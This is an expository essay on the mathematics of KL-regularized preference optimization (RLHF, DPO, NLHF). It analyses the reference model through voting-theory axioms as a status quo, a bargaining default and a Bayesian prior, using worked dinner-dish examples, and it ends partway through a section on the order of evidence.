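# The reference model as a status quo in KL-regularized preference optimization

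## From annotators' comparisons to a trained policy

A language model is a neural network that takes a prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate a response, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. In one of the later stages of building a model, developers train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the responses they favoured more likely.

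Preference training often penalizes a policy for moving away from the reference model, the model it started from at that stage. The result therefore depends on both people's comparisons and the probabilities that the reference model already assigned. The reference model looks rather like a status quo, an option that prevails unless votes displace it. It also resembles a prior belief that evidence revises, a bias, and a safeguard against faulty training signals. We need the mathematics of the penalty to choose among these readings and to work out what the axioms of voting theory then guarantee.

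### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the reference

In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly but may not answer questions. Given the prompt "What should I cook for a dinner party?", it may produce four more questions of the same sort, because many web pages list questions together. To make the model answer instead, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which people write prompts with good answers and the next-token training continues on these demonstrations. The model then usually names a dish.

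The reference is usually the fine-tuned model. For a fixed prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability the reference gives to response y, and π(y) the probability the model in training gives to it. The literature calls π a policy. Suppose only three responses to the dinner question matter: lasagne (ρ = 0.6), curry (ρ = 0.3), and risotto (ρ = 0.1).

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that alignment methods moved from written specifications to human judgments because people recognize acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it. In a typical set-up, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses, say curry and lasagne, and marks the better one.

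The standard way to turn such marks into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had anticipated in 1929. It gives every response a positive strength s, and the probability that a random annotator prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)).

A response three times as strong as another wins 75% of their comparisons. With the reward r(y) = log s(y), the same formula becomes P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If lasagne, curry and risotto have rewards 0, 1 and 2, annotators choose curry over lasagne 73% of the time and risotto over lasagne 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward leaves them unchanged.

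Some authors separate what an annotator values from how reliably the annotator acts on it. They give each response a utility u(y) and let the annotator pick a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). The comparison sharpness η is zero for someone who chooses at random and very large for someone who never errs. We can infer only the product r = ηu from the comparisons.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded comparisons most probable. This is ordinary statistical estimation if all annotators share one standard and merely make mistakes. But if annotators disagree, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting the rewards settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody chose explicitly.

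### The KL penalty and the optimal policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Take two responses. Moving from a reference of (0.99, 0.01) to a policy of (0.5, 0.5) costs 1.61, while moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01) costs only 0.64. Raising a response that the reference almost never produces is expensive, and raising one to which the reference gives probability zero costs infinitely much. In practice trainers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them under both models and averaging the difference in log-probability.

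The classical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for the policy that maximizes, for each prompt,

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖ρ).

The first term is the expected reward. The KL weight β sets the price of departure from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Collect both terms under one sum:

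J(π) = Σ π(y) (r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))).

Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) be its sum and let q(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Substituting gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖q).

The policy appears only in the last term, which is largest, at zero, when π = q. The optimum is therefore

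π(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

or, leaving out the constant, π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his 2026 course on post-training, calls it the "reward-tilted reference": take each reference probability, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescale. The table applies the formula to the dinner question with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| | Lasagne | Curry | Risotto |
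|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ρ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Policy at β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Policy at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Probability ratio π/ρ at β = 1 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 3.43 |
| Policy at β = 0.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

With a large β the policy stays close to the reference, and it converges to the reference as β grows without limit. As β shrinks towards zero, all probability moves to the response with the highest reward. The reference still matters in this limit, because responses that tie for the highest reward share the probability in proportion to ρ, and a response with ρ(y) = 0 has zero probability for every β.

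The middle rows matter most for what follows. At β = 1 risotto has the highest reward and the highest probability ratio, yet curry is the more probable response, because it started three times as high. For any two responses,

π(a)/π(b) = (ρ(a)/ρ(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β),

so annotators control the second factor and the reference supplies the first. If r = ηu, the exponent is η(u(a) − u(b))/β, and doubling the sharpness of the annotators has the same effect as halving the KL weight.

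The formula assumes that training can produce any distribution over responses for each prompt independently. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it will only approximate the formula's solution. Lambert also reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, train without a KL penalty, so the formula does not describe those systems.

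### Direct Preference Optimization

Fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the closed form makes the separate reward unnecessary. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z, which requires a sum over all possible responses, cancels. What remains is the probability that an annotator prefers a to b, expressed through the policy itself:

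P(a ≻ b) = σ( β log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − β log(π(b)/ρ(b)) ).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts π to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible under this formula. Its loss has no explicit penalty but still depends on the reference ρ. Minimizing the loss is the same Bradley–Terry fit with β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) in place of the reward, so if the policy can take any form, it ends at the same tilted reference.

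*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) states the condition under which this optimum exists and is unique. A chain of wins must lead from every response to every other, where one response wins against another if at least one annotator preferred it. If nobody prefers anything to lasagne, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward of lasagne goes to infinity, so no finite best fit exists. The condition is easy to meet when many people compare every pair. It holds for 1,320 of the 1,399 profiles in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people rank four candidate responses to a prompt.

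Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, which makes the tilt steep. Each response's strength enters the policy raised to the power 1/β = 10. With two responses, a 75% majority gives a strength ratio of 3, which multiplies the reference odds by 3^10, about 59,000. A 55% majority multiplies them by about 7.

### What the fitted reward has to do with the Borda count

In the Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. For pairwise comparisons, the Borda score of a response y is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a response z drawn from D, the pool that supplies the comparisons. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward, which can give each response any number, ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

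Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Assume unlimited data. A small increase in r(y) changes the Bradley–Terry loss at a rate equal to D(y) times the average, over z drawn from D, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z).

At the minimum, this rate is zero for every y in the pool, so the average of P(y ≻ z), which is the Borda score of y, equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)). If f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the pool, then every response y has a Borda score of f(r(y)). Since f is strictly increasing, the reward ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda score. The central identity was already in Zermelo's work, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues carried the theorem over to RLHF in 2024.

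Together, the theorem and the closed form imply that Borda(a) > Borda(b) exactly when π(a)/ρ(a) > π(b)/ρ(b). Annotators' comparisons therefore determine the order of the probability ratios, which measure how training changes the probability of each option. The final probabilities can be in a different order, as the table in the dinner example showed.

Borda scores favour broadly acceptable options, sometimes over the one a majority prefers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though a majority put blue first. The Bradley–Terry fit to these rankings gives strengths of roughly 4.7 for red, 3.5 for blue and 1 for green. With equal reference probabilities and β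 = 0.1, the optimal policy answers "red" about 95% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by RLHF on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from such a population, and it almost always answered "red".

The equivalence with Borda fails if developers first replace the split among annotators on each pair with the majority's choice. They then get Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Reward models that cannot set each response's score independently may also depart from Borda. If the pool D of compared responses comes from the reference model, the reference influences the reward as well as the starting probabilities. The closed form leaves out this dependence because it takes r as fixed.

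### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

A single score per response cannot represent a cycle, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore do without the reward. Their method, NLHF, learns a preference model that takes two responses and returns P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a random person prefers y. It then sets up a game between two policies. Each draws a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to its opponent's. With a KL penalty of weight τ on both sides, the payoff to π against π′ is

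P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖ρ) + τ KL(π′‖ρ).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, called the NLHF solution.

It satisfies an equation much like the closed form. Write P(y ≻ π) for the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π. Then

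π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Holliday and colleagues give the equation in terms of majority margins, which differ from these probabilities only by a scale and a constant. The win rate P(y ≻ π) replaces the reward, so π now appears on both sides and the "reward" of a response depends on the policy it helps to determine. With only two responses, the difference between their win rates does not depend on π. If 60% of people prefer a to b, that difference is 0.1, and the policy's odds of a against b are the reference odds multiplied by e^(0.1/τ). This factor is 2.7 at τ = 0.1 and about 270,000 at τ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues used for their reported experiments.

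Without the penalty, the solutions of the game are what voting theorists call maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras described in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. A lottery is a probability distribution over the options. It is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average, counting the margin by which voters prefer one option to another. If some option defeats each rival in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery gives it probability one, so in the colour example it always picks blue. For three people whose rankings form a cycle over three colours, it gives each colour probability one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved this connection for the game without a penalty, and Holliday and colleagues showed that as τ goes to zero, the regularized solutions can converge only to maximal lotteries.

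### A warning about symbols

Papers in this field use the same few Greek letters for different things, so a reader moving between them can easily get the direction of an effect wrong. In Halpern and colleagues, for example, a larger β means a weaker penalty. The notation in the left-hand columns below applies from here on, whatever letters the original papers use.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Symbols elsewhere |
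|---|---|---|
| Reference model | ρ | μ in Munos and colleagues, π with the subscript "base" in Halpern and colleagues |
| KL weight, reward-based training and DPO | β | 1/β in Halpern and colleagues, λ in Lambert |
| KL weight, NLHF | τ | 2τ in the margin form of Holliday and colleagues |
| Comparison sharpness | η | β in some papers |

Munos and colleagues also use β for a mixing parameter of their algorithm, η for its learning rate and ρ for the distribution of prompts.

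### Training as a voting rule

An ordinary probabilistic voting rule takes a profile, which records each voter's preferences between options, and returns a probability distribution over the options. In preference training, the annotators are the voters and the responses are the options, but the same profile leads to different policies from different reference models. Holliday and colleagues therefore define a *reference-dependent* probabilistic voting rule as a function F that takes a profile R and a reference distribution ρ over the same responses and returns a new distribution F(R, ρ). The profile may contain ties and missing comparisons. DPO with a given β and NLHF with a given τ are two such rules.

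The definition omits generalization. A real model trained to prefer "lasagne" will probably also raise the probability of "vegetable lasagne", a response no annotator saw, because the network represents the two similarly. In the voting rule, responses are just labels, and the profile is the only link between them. Holliday and colleagues chose this so that any odd result can be attributed to the aggregation and not to how the network represents responses. The omission is a considerable limitation, because Halpern and colleagues count generalization to new responses, new prompts and people outside the annotator pool among the features that set alignment apart from classical voting.

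Some evidence suggests that the abstraction is still a fair guide to the responses that annotators did compare. Holliday and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo models on CoVal profiles. After DPO, the models' distributions over the candidates matched the formula closely. After NLHF, the match was good overall, with some extreme outliers. In some of these, the formula assigns nearly all the probability to a response that the reference model almost never produces, but training moved probability to a more likely response instead.

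Four axioms from voting theory will serve as tests. Anonymity requires that the outcome stay the same when annotators swap preferences, so it can depend on how many annotators hold each view but not on who they are.

Neutrality requires equal treatment of the responses. If lasagne and curry swap places in everyone's preferences, their probabilities must swap in the outcome. For a reference-dependent rule, we must also specify whether ρ(lasagne) and ρ(curry) swap, a question that doesn't arise in ordinary voting theory. Unless qualified, "neutrality" will mean the version in which only the profile changes and ρ stays fixed. The version in which ρ changes along with the profile is weaker.

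The Pareto axiom, or unanimity, applies to pairs on which all annotators agree. For rules that return a ranking, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that if every voter ranks a above b, the output must too. For rules that return probabilities, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires π(a) ≥ π(b). When there is a reference ρ, one can also require training to multiply a's probability by at least as large a factor as b's, so that π(a)/ρ(a) ≥ π(b)/ρ(b). The two requirements are equivalent when ρ(a) = ρ(b), but otherwise a policy can satisfy one and violate the other.

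Suppose one annotator moves a response y up without reordering the other responses, while every other annotator's ranking and the reference stay the same. Monotonicity requires that the probability of y not fall. The requirement is the same whether one measures π(y) or π(y)/ρ(y), because ρ(y) is the same before and after the change.

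## The case for calling the reference a status quo

*Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes the status quo alternative as doing nothing, or keeping one's current or previous decision. The reference model fits this description literally. If developers skipped preference training, they would be left with ρ, and people who asked the dinner question would hear "lasagne" 60% of the time.

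Researchers mostly use terms other than "status quo" for the reference. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls it a "fixed baseline" that stabilizes training, and *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) calls it an anchor. Munos and colleagues mention staying close to "a known safe policy". Holliday and colleagues compare the reference to a prior belief, in line with *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Researchers can use any of these terms without accepting that the reference is a status quo in the voting theorist's sense, so the case for that view has to rest on the mathematics.

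### A head start that survives deadlock

Taking logarithms turns the formula for the odds between two responses into a sum:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(ρ(a)/ρ(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

The first term is the advantage that the reference gives a over b, and the second is the effect of the annotators' preferences. In units of reward, the reference's advantage is β log(ρ(a)/ρ(b)). If the reference favours b by 1,000 to 1, then a needs a reward 0.69 higher than b's to become equally likely at β = 0.1, and 6.9 higher at β = 1.

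When all rewards are equal, the second term is zero for every pair and training returns the reference unchanged. This happens when annotators split evenly on every pair, much as an existing law survives a tied vote. It can also happen when they don't split evenly. Suppose three annotators rank the dishes as follows:

- lasagne, curry, risotto
- curry, risotto, lasagne
- risotto, lasagne, curry

Two of the three prefer lasagne to curry, two prefer curry to risotto, and two prefer risotto to lasagne. Each dish wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, and DPO returns the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every β. A committee with these preferences would probably leave existing policy in place too. In contrast, NLHF's solution approaches one third for each dish as the penalty weight τ shrinks, whatever the reference was.

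A response with ρ(y) = 0 has an infinite handicap, so no vote can give it positive probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) assumes in its problem statement that the reference can produce every response a trained policy can. Exact zeros are rare in practice, because a language model gives every token some positive probability unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. Holliday and colleagues define their DPO and NLHF rules only for references without zeros.

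The zero-support limit is weaker evidence for the status quo reading than it appears. Enough votes in a referendum can overturn the existing law, but no reward can make the trained policy give a response that the reference never produces. Such a response is more like a proposal that nobody put on the ballot, and the power to exclude proposals belongs to whoever sets the agenda, not to the status quo.

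### Swapping the responses

Neutrality is a more direct test, because a voting rule that favours a status quo must violate it. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for lasagne, curry and risotto, and β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If lasagne and risotto swap places in every annotator's preferences, lasagne has reward 2 and risotto 0. A neutral rule would then swap their probabilities, giving lasagne 0.34 and risotto 0.28. The optimal policy instead gives lasagne 0.83 and risotto 0.02.

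If the two dishes also change places in the reference, lasagne gets 0.34 and risotto 0.28, as required. This holds whenever we relabel responses in both the rewards and the reference, because the closed form uses only a response's reward and reference probability. The NLHF equation has the same property.

With any non-uniform reference ρ, KL-regularized training is not neutral when responses are relabelled in the profile alone. If annotators split evenly on every pair, relabelling the responses doesn't change the profile, so a neutral rule must give every response equal probability. KL-regularized training returns ρ instead.

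Whether this is a defect depends on what people are choosing. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, find neutrality hard to dispute in elections between candidates. They note that one might reasonably favour the status quo when voting on constitutional amendments, so that change needs overwhelming support.

### How large a majority must be

Suppose there are two responses and a share p of annotators prefers a to b. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives a strength ratio of p/(1 − p). What follows is a fresh calculation from the formula that Holliday and colleagues give for DPO, not a theorem quoted from their paper. Substituting the strength ratio into the formula gives

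π(a)/π(b) = (ρ(a)/ρ(b)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Response a becomes the likelier of the two when the right-hand side exceeds one, which means

p/(1 − p) > (ρ(b)/ρ(a))^β.

The table shows the share of annotators that a needs.

| Reference odds for b against a | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 51% | 56% | 76% | 91% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 52% | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |
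| 1,000,000 to 1 | 53% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) comes close to this result. For two responses and β = 1, it shows that the policy reproduces the reward model's preference only if the reference is split evenly between them. If the reference gives one response a probability below one half, the policy gives that response a lower probability than the reward model would.

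In NLHF, a becomes more likely than b only if p, the share of annotators who prefer a, exceeds 1/2 + τ log(ρ(b)/ρ(a)). If the reference favors b by 1,000 to 1, a needs 55.5% at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used. At τ = 0.1 it would need 119%, which is impossible. Even if every annotator preferred a, its probability would rise only to 13%, leaving b with 87%.

These conditions look like supermajority rules, which keep the existing arrangement unless more than a simple majority votes to change it. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) describe such rules as having a default option that prevails if no other option reaches the required majority, even if nobody votes for the default. One of their examples is the two-thirds vote needed to override a US president's veto. At β = 0.1 and against odds of 1,000 to 1, *a* needs about the same majority. They add that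 the default is typically the status quo but that "logically any option could be so designated".

May's 1952 theorem, which concerns votes between two options, makes the comparison more exact. Goodin and List state it with five conditions: anonymity, monotonicity, neutrality (which they call symmetry), universal domain and positive responsiveness. Universal domain requires a verdict, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. Positive responsiveness requires that a single changed vote break a tie in the direction of the change.

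Simple majority voting is the only rule that satisfies all five conditions. To apply the theorem to DPO, take the verdict to be the response that is more likely after training. Anonymity, monotonicity and positive responsiveness hold. Universal domain requires a small extension, because the reward has no finite best fit when annotators are unanimous. Holliday and colleagues extend their rule to such cases by giving the unanimous favourite all the probability. Only symmetry fails, and it does so whenever ρ(a) and ρ(b) differ by enough to change a verdict. When the reference gives both responses equal probability, the required share is 50% at every β, and the verdict matches that of simple majority voting.

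Goodin and List classify supermajority rules in the same way, as rules that respond to single votes but lack symmetry. They argue that anyone who uses such a rule must justify both favouring the default and the size of the required majority. In KL-regularized training, developers settle the first question when they choose ρ, while the second depends on both ρ and β.

However, the resemblance to a supermajority rule holds only for which response ends up more likely. A simple majority always determines which response gains relative to the other, because π(a)/ρ(a) exceeds π(b)/ρ(b) exactly when p is above one half. The probability ratios alone therefore show no favouritism.

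The policy also changes gradually as support for a grows. Under a two-thirds rule, by contrast, a motion with 60% support fails and the law doesn't change. With reference odds of 1,000 to 1 against a and β = 0.1, 60% support raises a's probability from 0.1% to 5.5%, 70% support raises it to 83%, and 75% support raises it to 98%. A 40% minority can keep b more likely than a, but it has no veto in the usual sense because it can't stop a's probability from rising.

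The default is also a lottery, so there isn't one privileged option that all the others challenge. In the dinner example, curry starts ahead of risotto but behind lasagne. At β = 1, when only two dishes compete, curry needs 67% to overtake lasagne, while risotto needs 75% to overtake curry and 86% to overtake lasagne. Goodin and List mention a broader class of rules that set different thresholds for different options, some above one half and some below. KL-regularized training probably belongs with those rules rather than with the ordinary supermajority rule.

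### Nash's disagreement point

A lottery can serve as the default in bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way, and neither of whom can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He set both people's utilities to zero at the outcome where they fail to cooperate, which later writers call the disagreement point. From a few assumptions about fair and rational bargains, he deduced that they will agree on the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

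The reference resembles a disagreement point in that it is where things stand if nobody acts, and the optimization measures departures from it. Unlike annotators, however, bargainers can refuse a departure. Suppose that ρ = (0.5, 0.5), β = 1, and 70% of annotators prefer a. Then π(a) = 0.7, and the 30% who prefer b are worse off because their chance of getting it falls from 50% to 30%. Two bargainers with these opposed preferences could find no lottery that both liked better than the default, because any change that helps one hurts the other, so either could refuse to move and keep the even split.

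The penalty does guarantee something for annotators taken together. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives the short argument. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the regularized objective as the reference does, and the reference pays no penalty. Hence

Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ ρ(y) r(y) ≥ β KL(π‖ρ) ≥ 0,

so average reward never falls below its level under the reference. In the 70% example it rises by 0.17, against a KL divergence of 0.08. This protects the single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons. It doesn't protect the 30%, whose own utilities appear nowhere in the formula.

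The reference can also persist where a disagreement point would not. For example, two equal groups of annotators might value three responses differently. The first group values a at 1, c at 0.8 and b at 0, while the second values b at 1, c at 0.8 and a at 0. If the reference gives a and b probability 0.49 each and c 0.02, each group expects a utility of about 0.5. Both groups would prefer to switch to c, and Nash's bargaining solution chooses c with certainty. But if annotators report their preferences without error, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, so DPO and NLHF both return the reference unchanged. The comparisons show that each group prefers its favourite to c, but not that c is nearly as good, and annotators never compare c with a random draw from the reference.

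RLHF, DPO and NLHF do not use the reference as a real disagreement point, but a method could. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning with several objectives needs a fallback for each agent, which designers must specify but usually leave implicit. Each annotator's expected utility under ρ could be that fallback, and training could then maximize the product of everyone's gains over it. This would give each annotator the same protection as Nash's bargainers, but it would require knowing individual utilities.

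### Choice with status quo bias

The third established notion comes from the theory of individual choice. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) recounts an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which almost half the participants chose the first of two goods when offered both. When he gave other participants the first good and let them exchange it for the second, about 90% kept it. Starting with the first good thus raised the odds of ending up with it from roughly 1 to 1 to about 9 to 1. In the log-odds formula, a reference that favors one of two equally rewarded responses by 9 to 1 has the same effect.

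Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a theory of rational choice that allows for such behaviour. Kovach and Suleymanov (2021), in *Reference Dependence and Random Attention*, restate the theory's axiom of status quo bias. If someone chooses x from a menu when y is the status quo, then x must be the only choice from the same menu when x is the status quo. For example, someone who leaves an old job for a new one should not then want to move to a third job that was available all along.

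We can test KL-regularized training against this axiom by treating whole policies as the options and the current reference ρ as the status quo. The trainer picks the policy π with the highest expected reward minus the penalty β KL(π‖ρ). *Costly switching from a status quo* studies choices of this form, in which an agent maximizes utility minus a switching cost that, like the KL penalty, depends on both the status quo and the alternative.

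The axiom holds on menus of two policies. A trainer moves from ρ to π only if the gain in expected reward covers a positive penalty, so π has the higher expected reward and the trainer would not move back. The axiom fails on the menu of all policies, because a policy chosen in one round of training may not be chosen again once it becomes the status quo. With ρ = (0.5, 0.5), β = 1 and 70% support for a, the first round gives π(a) = 0.7. If developers make that policy the new reference and train on the same comparisons again, the second round gives 0.84 and a third gives 0.93.

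The axiom fails because the KL divergence penalizes one long step more than two short ones. Going straight from 0.5 to 0.84 incurs a penalty of 0.26, while stopping at 0.7 on the way incurs penalties of 0.08 and then 0.06. If the penalty for switching satisfied the triangle inequality, a detour would never have a smaller total penalty than the direct route, so the axiom would hold and the first choice would be final.

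The same problem appears if we replace the penalty with a cap. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, for RLHF and NLHF, penalizing the divergence is equivalent to capping it at a suitable value. The capped version is close in form to the 2013 model of Masatlioglu and Ok, in which an agent maximizes utility over only the options that are appealing from the status quo. They show that under the stronger axiom the "appealing from" relation must be transitive, so if y is appealing from x and z from y, then z is appealing from x. A cap on KL divergence isn't transitive, because two steps that are each within the cap can together exceed it.

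Kovach and Suleymanov also propose conditions for choices that are partly random, which suit a language model better if we treat single responses as the options. Their Status Quo Monotonicity requires that an option be most likely to be chosen when it is the status quo. The closed form passes the natural version of this test. With rewards held fixed, raising a response's reference probability while reducing the others in proportion always raises its final probability, so the reference gives a response an advantage, as a status quo should. Their more demanding Status Quo Asymmetry requires that if x is sometimes chosen when y is the status quo, y is never chosen when x is. A reference of (0.9, 0.1) fails this condition because both responses keep some probability, whichever one has the 0.9.

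Repeated rounds also matter outside choice theory, because developers do not have to keep the reference fixed. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* studies dynamics in which each agent recomputes its anchor every round from its neighbours' beliefs, so the sequence of steps optimizes no fixed objective. For a single model trained k times on the same rewards, with the reference reset after each round, the closed form gives π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(k r(y)/β). The original reference ρ keeps the same weight, while the weight on the annotators' preferences grows k times as large. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, and the share of annotators needed to overturn reference odds of 1,000 to 1 falls from 99.9% to 67%.

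## The case for calling the reference a prior belief

A statistician would find the closed form familiar. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e is

P(h | e) ∝ P(h) × P(e | h).

In Bayes' rule, P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before seeing the evidence e. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of e if h were true. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. In π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), the reference ρ takes the place of the prior, and the exponentiated reward takes the place of the likelihood.

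The main claim of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, is that the reference is a prior belief. Without the KL penalty, maximizing expected reward puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, which they call distribution collapse. They think this would be wrong even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should produce varied text. With the penalty, the optimum is a posterior, and training approximates it by variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

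Korbak and colleagues also make an empirical argument. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the divergence term, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and isn't reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of the KL-regularized method. This is a good argument for aiming at a target distribution, but it doesn't settle whether the reference in that target is a belief about anything.

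### What the evidence is

The Bayesian reading needs an event for the likelihood to describe, because rewards are not observations. *BRAIn* (2024) uses the event that a response is good. The supervised fine-tuned model is the prior over responses, and the posterior is the distribution of responses given that the response is good.

We can turn exp(r(y)/β) into the probability of such an event by subtracting the highest reward from every reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the dinner example at β = 1, lasagne then counts as good with probability 0.14, curry with probability 0.37 and risotto with probability 1. Suppose we draw a dish from the reference, keep it with that probability, and otherwise draw again. We keep about 29% of draws, of which 28% are lasagne, 38% curry and 34% risotto, the same distribution as the optimal policy.

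Filtering and fine-tuning are therefore two ways of reaching the same distribution, which Korbak and colleagues consider a practical advantage of their view. Developers can decide what distribution they want and then choose a method for approximating it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to whole sequences of an agent's steps.

The KL weight determines how strongly the evidence shifts the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong, and as equivalent to treating the observation as absolute truth when the penalty is very weak.

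*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the reading to DPO. It defines the information that would turn the reference into the trained policy through an event X, such as the response being safe, that depends only on the response and not on the model that wrote it. This information is represented by the distribution proportional to π(y)/ρ(y). For the dinner question at β = 1, this distribution gives lasagne 0.09, curry 0.24 and risotto 0.67, which is the policy that training would have produced from a uniform reference.

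Won and colleagues prove that if the comparisons encode this information, DPO's reward β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) is, up to a constant, the only form that recovers the target policy. In a synthetic test built to meet that condition, DPO came closer to the target than four other training objectives. They also report that real instruction-following datasets fit this account better than the assumption that comparisons describe the target policy directly.

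However, almost any change to a model can be written as a Bayesian update. Won and colleagues prove that a suitable event X exists for every pair of distributions without zeros. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) similarly points out that one can always construct a "secret" reward function for an aligned model, even if its developers never used one. If every policy is a posterior from every reference, we learn very little from the form of a single update. A more demanding test is whether the same evidence has the same effect whatever the prior.

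### Evidence in either order

Suppose someone reads two newspaper columns and revises their opinions after each. Pettigrew and Weisberg observe in *Jeffrey Pooling* that the order shouldn't matter, since the reader ends with the same total information. This requirement is called commutativity.

Ordinary Bayesian conditioning gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. Richard Jeffrey's rule, a well-known generalization that covers evidence that changes the probability of a proposition without making it certain, does not. If one report sets the probability of rain to 0.8 and a later one sets it to 0.3, someone using the rule ends at 0.3. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, they end at 0.8. As *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) puts it, the second piece of evidence "overwrites" the first.

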